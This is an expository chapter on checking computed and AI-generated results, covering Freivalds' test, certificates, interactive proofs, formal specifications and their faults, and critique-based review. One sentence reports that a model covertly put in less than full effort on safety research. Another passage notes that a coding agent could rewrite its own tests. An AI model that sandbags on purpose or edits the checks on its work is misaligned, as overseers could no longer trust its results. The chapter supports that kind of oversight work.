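Sorting is easy to check because the specification is easy to test directly. For a matrix product, the direct test is to multiply the matrices again, which takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n tables of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test, which opened up a new area of research on programs that certify their results, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). To test the claim that AB = C:

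1. Draw a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Pass C if A(Br) and Cr are equal, and reject it otherwise.

A correct product always passes. A wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, and the i-th entry is

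d × rⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ).

Whatever the other bits are, the two possible values of rⱼ give two different totals, so at most one of them can be zero.

For example, the product of the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model writes 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the test gets (41, 93) from the original matrices and (41, 94) from the model's answer, so it rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0, so the test accepts the answer. Two of the four possible columns r expose the error.

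Twenty trials with new random bits let a wrong product through with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. According to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), each trial takes three products of a matrix and a column, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, twenty trials need about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product again.

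Repeated review by a model doesn't improve like this, because every review may miss the same errors. Each trial of Freivalds' test catches any wrong product with probability at least 1/2, and the checker draws new random bits for each trial, so the trials are independent. This guarantee doesn't require measuring how the checker's errors correlate with the author's.

A fixed test can miss the same error every time. For example, suppose a test compares the row and column totals of C with the totals that AB should have. Adding 1 to two opposite corners of a 2 × 2 matrix and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves all the totals unchanged, so the test never detects the error. Freivalds' test catches this error in half of all trials. *Gaussian Variant* points out that a well-known checksum method has infinitely many such undetectable errors.

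The random bits help only if the author has to submit C before the checker draws them. An author who knew r in advance could choose a wrong C for which Cr is correct. In a review loop, the checker should therefore draw new bits in every round. The chance that it accepts a wrong product in any of T rounds is then at most T/2²⁰, even if the author learns from every rejection. For a budget of 8 rounds, that is at most 1 in 131,072. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer that rounds numbers, the comparison needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass.

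Drawing the random numbers from a larger set makes a single trial less likely to miss an error. *Maverick* (2026), a system for outsourcing a language model's computations to an untrusted server, describes a version of the test that uses a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The probability that one trial misses an error is then at most one divided by the number of elements. Since running a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, such tests can show that a server did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the model's answer is true.

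### Certificates

Some results are hard to check on their own but easy to check with extra information, called a certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in Communications of the ACM, points out that confirming that two lists contain the same items is essentially as hard as sorting. In the article's solution, the sorting program outputs a list of positions along with its result. For the input [3, 1, 3] and the output [1, 3, 3], the certificate [2, 1, 3] means the first item of the output came from position 2 of the input, the second from position 1, and the third from position 3.

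A validator reads through the certificate once and confirms that each position exists, that no position appears twice, and that the items match. The article's validator, which also checks the order, is 14 lines long and has a formal proof of correctness. Because it refers only to the specification, the same validator works for every sorting function a loop writes. The validator may reject a correct list if the certificate is wrong, so using a certificate can reduce completeness.

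The length of a certificate can depend on the answer. For a SAT problem, an assignment that makes the formula true is its own certificate, but certifying that no assignment works takes a proof, which may be extremely long. SAT solvers commonly produce both kinds of certificate because their code is too heavily optimized to inspect.

Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, showed how run-time checks provide partial correctness. Let φ be any program, P its precondition and Q its postcondition. Suppose someone has proved that whenever check(x, y) passes on a valid input x, Q(x, y) holds. Then

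{P(x)} y := φ(x); if not check(x, y) then abort {Q(x, y)}

is true whatever φ does, because the program reaches the end only if the check has passed. The proof never examines φ, which could be a language model.

Bartsch and Goerigk's φ was the Relais Master, an AI system that planned tests for the relay circuits that control German railways. A good test plan detects every defect and switches the relays as few times as possible. Only the first requirement matters for safety, so the checker tests only that one. They wrote the checker in a simple subset of Lisp and used a theorem prover to prove it sound for circuits without diodes, resistors or capacitors. They didn't need to prove that the Relais Master always finds a plan, or that the checker passes every good one.

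The argument also requires that φ cannot interfere with the check. Bartsch and Goerigk ran the checker as a separate program that received only the circuit and the plan as text. This precaution matters more for a coding agent that can edit files, because tests it can rewrite are not an external checker.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message, but a checker can learn more by asking questions. Suppose a powerful program claims that two networks of points and lines, G and H, are really different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, the renaming would be an easy certificate. It is much less obvious what could certify a difference. The checker can proceed as follows:

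1. Flip a coin in secret to choose G or H, rename its points at random, and send the result to the program.
2. Ask which of the two networks it came from.
3. Reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

If G and H are different, a powerful enough program can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled network contains no information about the coin, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. After twenty rounds, a false claim passes with probability less than one in a million, as in Freivalds' test.

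This is an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition:

- completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε₁;
- soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever prover it faces.

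The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has such a proof, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. The honest prover may need that time too.

A bound that holds for every prover is a much stronger guarantee than a low measured error rate, which can stop holding when developers train the author to please the reviewer. In a sound interactive proof, the chance of a false acceptance is at most ε₂ even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power, so training a model against the verifier cannot raise it above ε₂.

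### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to act as provers. A model gives an answer and then has to get it accepted by a verifier written and proved sound by people. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on inputs from a particular distribution. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, while β is an average for one model over one distribution of inputs.

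Their example was the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. A suitable certificate for this problem consists of two more numbers. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a model can supply −1 and 3, because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier confirms this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6.

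| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier rejected 4% of the best prover's answers. In 1.4% of cases the answer was wrong, and in the other 2.6% it was right but the proof failed. A user of the self-proving model knows that every accepted answer is right, but needs another way to handle the rejected 4%. The model trained only on answers gives its users more correct answers, but they can't tell which ones are wrong.

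Amit and colleagues suggest generating the answer again or finding a better model. Generating again is a review loop with a sound checker. The 96% doesn't predict how well this would work because, as with the 4/δ theorem, a model can have a high average and still always fail on some inputs. The example is only a demonstration, since Euclid's algorithm, a short program, computes greatest common divisors without error.

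### When people have to do the checking

Many questions have no checking program, but people can still check details. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a review with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a person picks a detail to check. The person rejects the claim if a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the probability of ever accepting one stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model answers.

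One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks one of them, a randomly chosen check exposes the problem with probability 1/J. This guarantee is valid, but it can take many checks to make a false acceptance unlikely. With 20 requirements, reducing the chance of one to 5% takes 59 random checks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be quicker. More checks also give a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake. If the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time.

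Freivalds' test avoids this problem because each trial combines all the entries. If a product with a million entries contains a single error, checking 20 random entries has a 0.002% chance of finding it, while 20 trials of Freivalds' test almost always find it. Random checks of details work well only when any error shows up in many places.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) addresses computations that depend on human judgements, such as a program that combines people's opinions of thousands of passages. Earlier work often used debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, but debate requires the models to be equally able and one of them to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi instead use a single prover. Their proofs are doubly efficient, meaning that the prover's work is feasible and the verifier's is much smaller.

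The prover commits to a full record of the questions and answers, and proves that this record leads to the claimed result. The verifier asks a person a few of the questions and compares their answers with the record. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share ε of the answers never changes the result. To change the result, a cheating prover must falsify more than that share, which makes the cheating easy to find. The most efficient version needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, which is on the order of a hundred for ε = 1%, however many judgements the full computation uses. That version is secure only against provers with realistic computing power, while others are secure against any prover but require more work.

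Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for all computations, because the result may depend on every answer. Their motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, seems to have this problem. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority. But with five people judging each of 1,000 passages, changing three of the 5,000 answers can change the verdict on one passage and so on the whole contract. So ε has to be below 0.06%, which makes 1/ε more than 1,600, higher than the number of passages. The method suits questions whose answer depends on the overall balance of many judgements.

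### What a pass establishes

Most loops that write software use standard tools as checkers, and their verdicts mean very different things. The table applies four of them to the sorting task:

| Checker | What a pass establishes | The faulty bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The function is right on the lists tried | Passes if no test list has a repeat |
| Type checker | Any result is a list of numbers | Passes |
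| Bounded model checker | The function is right on every list up to a set size | Fails at length 2 |
| Proof assistant | The stated theorem, for example that the function sorts every finite list | Has no valid proof |

The type checker is hard to rank because it covers all inputs, which tests don't, but guarantees so little that a function that always returns the empty list would pass. The table also depends on the specification and the checker being correct, which is the subject of the next section.

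Tests are most likely to miss errors that occur only in rare situations. As with the clean samples in an earlier section, the chance that N independent tests all miss an error is (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the share of test inputs that would expose it. For the faulty bubble sort, r is the share of test lists with a repeated item. Only about one in 100,000 lists of five random numbers between 1 and a million contains a repeat, so a thousand such tests miss the error 99% of the time. With numbers between 1 and 10, 70% of lists contain a repeat, and five tests find the error 99.7% of the time.

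*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows what can happen when a loop relies on such tests. Language models wrote programs that simulate simple physical systems, and a program passed if it reproduced a sample of recorded movements. In one system, a cart rolls along a track that ends at a wall. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs reached it, so a sample of 100 runs would miss it 79% of the time. In this system and a pendulum with a similar stop, whenever the sample contained no collisions, the model wrote a program that left out the barrier and passed.

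A planning program then used the faulty simulation to steer the cart. The simulation predicted a large reward beyond the wall, so the planner drove the cart against the wall and kept it there in every episode. Random runs almost never triggered the error, but it ruined every planner run because the planner sought the reward that the simulation wrongly predicted. In one analysis, only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the test could be shown to detect the error. Test inputs should therefore resemble the inputs a program will receive in use.

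More capable models reduce this problem only when the sample contains the evidence. On the cart and the pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included a collision. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, no model recovered the rule in 156 attempts.

A bounded model checker covers every input up to a certain size, so finding a bug within that limit does not depend on luck. For functions that only compare and move items, this can even be done by hand, because such a function treats [2, 2] and [7, 7] alike. Lists of up to four items have only 93 patterns of smaller, equal and greater items, so 93 tests cover them all. Lists of ten items have more than 100 million patterns. Model checkers use logic to avoid trying every case separately, but this growth still limits the size of input they can check.

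A proof can cover inputs of every size. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained components, attached to language models, that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements. Tests went up to size 1,000. Proofs then established that the components from all 23 successful training runs answer correctly at every size, and Lean checked the proofs for nine of them. Another component was right on all 3,000 random test cases with no limit on its steps, but the proof procedure rejected it because it failed on chains of four or more statements within the allowed number of steps. The proofs assume that the language model passes the right input to the component, and only measurement can show how often it does.

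A proof assistant also makes a model's bad guesses harmless, as Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*. Mathematicians value the same property when they work with one another. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that they like being able to collaborate with people they have never met.

### Exact feedback does not guarantee success

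A sound checker guarantees that any answer it accepts is right, but the model still has to produce a correct answer. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested models on university-level theorems in Lean. The models proved between 1% and 22% of the theorems, although the checker was equally reliable for every model. GPT-5.4 proved 11%, but correctly answered 64% of related questions that required only a final answer. These models are well behind the best of December 2026, so the rates are out of date as a measure of what AI can prove.

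When Yuan and colleagues gave models Lean's error messages for up to three turns, two models improved, mainly by fixing syntax and similar local mistakes. The remaining failures came from gaps in the argument or from using theorems that didn't apply. An error message can identify the line that fails, but it doesn't supply the missing idea. Access to more tools helped. Codex, which ran GPT-5.4 and could search Lean's library, proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove alone. Most of the successful agent proofs were short, and few needed a long chain of new intermediate results.

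A loop can fail even when the feedback identifies every error. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a program listed every remaining violation of rules such as an exact word count, yet some models rarely satisfied all the rules. Depending on the type of rule, between 79% and 90% of the failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, and about half or more ended with three identical drafts in a row.

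Deleting the earlier conversation helped two small models stop repeating the same draft. On the word-count task, the share of next drafts that were new rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. Since a repeated draft predicts failure and is easy to detect, a loop could start afresh or switch models when it sees one. The checker never accepted a text that broke the rules, so the loop was partially correct for every model, even those that rarely succeeded.

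### What machine-checked loops have delivered

With strong models, the same arrangement now produces results that used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

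The scope of each proof matters as much as the number of libraries. One theorem, for example, is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This covers far more inputs than ordinary tests do, but it leaves out larger inputs, multithreaded programs, and uses of the library that the test programs don't contain. "Verified" here means only that the test programs are free of such crashes within these limits, so a library function could still return wrong results.

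The most striking result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach, so the loop was not unattended, although Claude did much of the final stretch without his guidance.

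The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it within a day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By comparison, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

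Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks by an outside mathematician. These confirmed the original hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. They also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length, which had appeared on November 25. The checks establish that the formal statements follow from Lean's axioms. People still have to read the statements to confirm that they express the hypothesis, but the statements are short, and mathematicians had already formalized an equivalent one in Lean by 2020. People can rely on the result without following the proof or understanding how Claude found it.

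OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026 was more mixed. An unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

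OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean rejects a derivation that depends on a wrong sign, but it can't detect a wrong sign in the theorem being formalized or in a written argument that differs from the code. A sign error in a paper with valid proof code would therefore point to a mismatch between the paper and its code, whereas in a paper without code it could be anywhere in the argument. Readers of the roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code have to rely on human referees or check the mathematics themselves.

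## Checking the specification, and working without one

A sound checker confirms that an output meets the specification, so it can't detect an error in the specification itself. If the specification leaves out a requirement, a proof assistant will accept a function that doesn't meet it. More rounds of review or a better checker won't catch the omission.

### How a specification can be wrong

The table gives four faulty specifications for sorting lists of whole numbers (zero and up), each with a bad function that meets it.

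| Fault | Faulty specification | A wrong function that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The output is in order | Always returns the empty list |
| Precondition too narrow | On lists without repeats, the output is in order and has exactly the input's items | The faulty bubble sort |
| Vacuous precondition | On lists with fewer than 1 item and more than 1,000, the output is in order and has exactly the input's items | Any function at all |
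| Mistranslation into Lean | Every difference yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ is at least zero, and the output has exactly the input's items | Returns its input unchanged |

The vacuous precondition was meant to accept lists of 1 to 1,000 items, but its writer mistakenly reversed both comparisons, so no list satisfies it. With no valid inputs, the Hoare triple has no counterexample, whatever the function does.

The mistranslated condition holds for every list, in any order, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero. For example, 3 − 5 is 0. The condition still looks right to anyone who reads it as ordinary arithmetic.

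Similar faults occur in software with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of the same service or data on several computers. The code of one system, IronFleet, recognised repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and if the server doesn't recognise the repeat, a single payment could go through twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation.

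IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correct behavior did not include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether the omission was an error therefore depends on what users expected, and no proof can determine that.

Chapar, another of the three systems, had a check that was always true. In one of its examples, a program stores a photo and then a message announcing it, and any program that sees the message should also find the photo. The check tested for the message instead of the photo, and it ran only after a program had found the message.

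### Errors in translation

Most people state what they want in ordinary language, and a person or a model has to turn it into a formal statement. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, measured how often models get this wrong. Their system is for university students who write proofs in ordinary language. Models translate each step of a proof into a Lean statement, try to prove the statement, and report the result in ordinary language. Experts compared the steps from 23 sessions in a linear algebra course with their Lean versions:

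| Student's step | Steps | Mistranslated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

Mistranslation was about eleven times as common for incorrect steps as for correct ones, and incorrect steps are the ones a check most needs to get right. In 12 cases, the cause was a repair loop inside the system. For example, if a student left out a transpose and the matrix sizes no longer matched, the Lean statement did not compile. The loop passed the error message back to the model, which revised the statement until it compiled. This corrected the student's mistake, although the model had been instructed to preserve mistakes. Lean could then prove a statement that the student had not written. The compiler reliably detected statements that made no sense in Lean, but nothing in the loop checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Any loop that revises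 a specification until a tool accepts it risks changing the meaning in this way.

Other mistranslations came from vague steps, which the models turned into stronger claims than the student had made. All these rates come from one system and one course, so they are only a rough guide to other work.

LeanSide also tested a remedy, in which students saw each Lean statement translated back into ordinary language by a model that had not seen the student's text. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, yet they agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps and 87% of the faithful ones. If those rates held for all 1,155 steps, students would approve about 970 faithful translations and only 7 wrong ones, so mistranslations would fall from 3.5% of all steps to 0.7% of the approved ones. Students would also object to about 145 faithful translations, which would take time but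 let no error through. A researcher asked the students about the translations during the sessions, so people working alone would probably catch fewer mistakes.

### The rest of the trusted base

A correct specification is only one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to mean what it appears to mean. For a verified sorting function, the rest includes:

- the checker, which must reject invalid proofs;
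- the axioms, which must not contradict one another;
- the scripts that start the checker and report its verdict;
- the compiler, which turns the code in the proof into the program that runs;
- the hardware;
- assumptions about the environment, for example that the computer has enough memory and that no other program changes the list during the sort.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes testing CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid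 programs.

Researchers found six errors of this kind in CompCert, all in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. In one, the compiled program evaluated "−1 is at most 1" as false because the front end had chosen the wrong kind of comparison.

Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers such as −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected these numbers, as the developers had assumed it would, so this gap in the trusted base caused no wrong results.

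Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes, but no errors in CompCert's verified optimization stages. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its optimization stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code from the newer version. Regehr, a member of the team, later ran a million random programs through each of two further versions and again found no CompCert bugs. By the 3/n rule for clean samples, a million clean results mean an error rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of program Csmith generates, which in 2011 did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. The second million programs also revealed no errors in the widely used compilers GCC and Clang, so random testing of this kind no longer shows an advantage for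 CompCert.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in their three verified systems. Besides the two in the specifications, they were:

| Where | Faults |
|---|---|
| Verification tools (3) | A build tool overlooked a crash of the prover and passed the program. An interrupted verification run reported no errors. The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. |
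| Network code (5) | A server assumed that every request arrives in one piece. A client could hide several commands in one request. Repeated messages overwrote newer data. A single lost message hid an update for good. Fragments of a failed message got into later ones. |
| Disk code (3) | A half-written log entry kept a server from restarting. A server erased its old backup before writing the new one. After a temporary error, a server acted as if it had no backup. |
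| Resource limits (3) | A buffer was too small for large messages. A server tried to send messages larger than the network allows. A function ran out of stack memory on a very long list. |

After the mismatched libraries crashed the prover, the build tool reported success for any program, including one with a plainly false assertion. The function that ran out of memory came from verified code. Its proof was valid but did not cover the function's memory use.

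Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no error in how the verified systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol errors in one year, with at least one in each. The unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs, so the counts don't measure the benefit of verification. But the researchers give a good reason to expect a benefit. A verified component can fail only if the code contains an error and the specification or the checker contains a matching one.

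This protection is weaker when one model writes both the code and the specification. If its sorting function mishandles repeated items, its specification may contain the same error, and checking the code against the specification would then not reveal it.

### Preparing the specification and the checker

Most of these faults are avoidable if whoever sets up the loop takes four steps:

1. Fix the specification before the first draft.
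2. Keep the specification, the tests and the checker where the author cannot edit them.
3. Submit deliberately wrong programs, and confirm that they fail.
4. Have a person read the theorem statement and the list of axioms that the proof uses.

Settling the specification before drafting begins prevents the author from adjusting it to suit a draft. A model that can't prove the faulty bubble sort correct could otherwise add the precondition "without repeats", and the proof would succeed. For the same reason, the final check should run outside the author's workspace, on a clean copy of the specification and tests. If the specification needs to change, a person should approve the change, and earlier passes no longer count.

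For sorting, four wrong programs test the main requirements:

| Wrong program | Requirement that should exclude it |
|---|---|
| Returns the empty list | The output contains the input's items |
| Returns its input unchanged | The output is in order |
| Sorts but drops repeats | Each value occurs as often as in the input |
| The faulty bubble sort | The function returns on every finite list |

If one of these wrong programs passes, the specification or the checker has a gap. With tests, it is easy to see whether a program passes. With a proof assistant, a program passes if anyone can prove that it meets the specification, so one failed attempt doesn't show that no proof exists.

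Fonseca and colleagues automated the search for such gaps with a tool that disables random parts of a verified program and runs the verifier again. It took an average of 18 attempts in one IronFleet function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third to find a change that removed the handling of repeated requests and still passed. A person has to check each change that passes, because some only remove behavior that nobody needs.

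The checker needs the same kind of test. If the developers had submitted a program asserting 0 = 1 under the same conditions as the real run, they would have noticed that the build tool passed it. The unverified parts of a system need ordinary tests, including tests with lost messages and failed disk operations. A toolkit that combined all these methods detected 13 of the 16 faults.

A reader of the theorem statement can skip the proof but not the definitions, because "sorted" in a formal statement means whatever it is defined to mean. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof contains "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean provisionally accept a statement without a proof.

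### Answers that nobody can check in full

All of this requires a specification, which research proposals, advice and most prose don't have. When a loop writes these, "accepted" means only that a reviewer approved the output. The reviewer may also not be trying its best. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put in less than its full effort on some safety research.

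Some tasks have right or wrong answers that are too long or difficult for anyone to check in full. For these, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a weaker standard called critique-resilient correctness, which depends on a set of critics, a verifier and a budget for the verifier's work.

A critic must support each objection with a witness, a specific piece of evidence that the verifier can check by looking at a small part of the answer. A counterexample, a failing test and a mistake in one line of algebra are all witnesses. Within its budget, the verifier upholds the objection, rejects it or leaves it unresolved, and it must never uphold an invalid one. An answer is critique-resilient if the verifier upholds no objection against it. Critics may also object that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in the time available, so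 an author can't make an answer critique-resilient by being vague.

If the verifier upholds a claimed error, the answer is certainly wrong. Surviving review is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because every answer survives when there are no critics, and an answer that survives one group of critics may fail against a larger one. Anyone reporting a pass should therefore name the critics and the verifier and state the size of the budget.

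Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, which made 352 questions and 2,464 attempts. A question counted only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived objections from all the other models, which left 1,897 attempts. The model that wrote the question was then the only critic of each attempt. The remaining models voted on its objections, and people decided when the vote was not unanimous.

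| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 78 |
| Objection to the answer upheld | 593 |
| Answer survived | 1,226 |

Each answer had already passed review by the model that wrote it, in a loop of at most five rounds. An outside critic still raised an objection that stood against about a third of the answers (593 of 1,819). Outside criticism added a great deal to self-review in this test, but several of the models were weak even for their time, and a critic would probably find fewer problems in answers from current models.

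Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged that 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so if those judgements are right, at least 2.1% of the answers in these comparisons were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. For pairs of answers from the strongest models, the contradiction rate was at most 0.4%.

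The method needs little human work. Across the main experiment and earlier trials, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human rulings with a weak model's, such as GPT-3.5's, the ranking of the eight models barely changed. But a ranking averages over many verdicts, so this doesn't show that a weak model can be trusted with any single verdict.

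### Judging research proposals

Marro and colleagues warn against using their method where errors have no witnesses. Much of what matters in a research proposal can be wrong in this way. A critic can show that a planned experiment could not distinguish two hypotheses, but no counterexample can show that a project isn't worth six months of work. Expert opinion is the usual substitute, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can predict it.

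Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident of both scores. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

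Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. Guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will land ten or more points from 50% about one time in 20, so 60% is barely distinguishable from luck, especially since it is the highest of 19 scores. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and by about as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill.

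Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric in their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on proposals written for the same question, but that result is based on only 18 pairs.

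The researchers often disagreed with one another too. For proposals written for the same question, Baig and colleagues calculated how often one researcher's preference matched those of colleagues who had not taken part in the same discussion:

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
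| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure comes from 19 comparisons. The estimate of 77% for human experts therefore applies to unusually clear cases. For a typical pair of proposals, one expert's preference barely helped predict another's, so the results of a loop that relied on a single expert's approval would depend heavily on the choice of expert.

Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both the human and the model scores, but nobody has tested this.

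Experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a proposal is good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that the researchers used. This comparison would count a good idea that nobody pursued against a model. But expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than missed opportunities.

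The same reviewers found that AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Presentation is easy for a reviewer to judge and for an author to improve, so repeated revision in a review loop could make a proposal more likely to pass without making the research more likely to work.

When a loop writes proposals, a program can still confirm that the cited papers exist and that the budget adds up, and critics can look for specific flaws they can point to in the text, such as an experiment with no control group. The loop can then deliver the proposal with the results of those checks, the critics' objections and the author's replies. Several people should judge separately whether the project is worth doing, and then discuss it. If they still disagree, whoever has to decide should see the reasons on both sides, because an average score would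 hide them.
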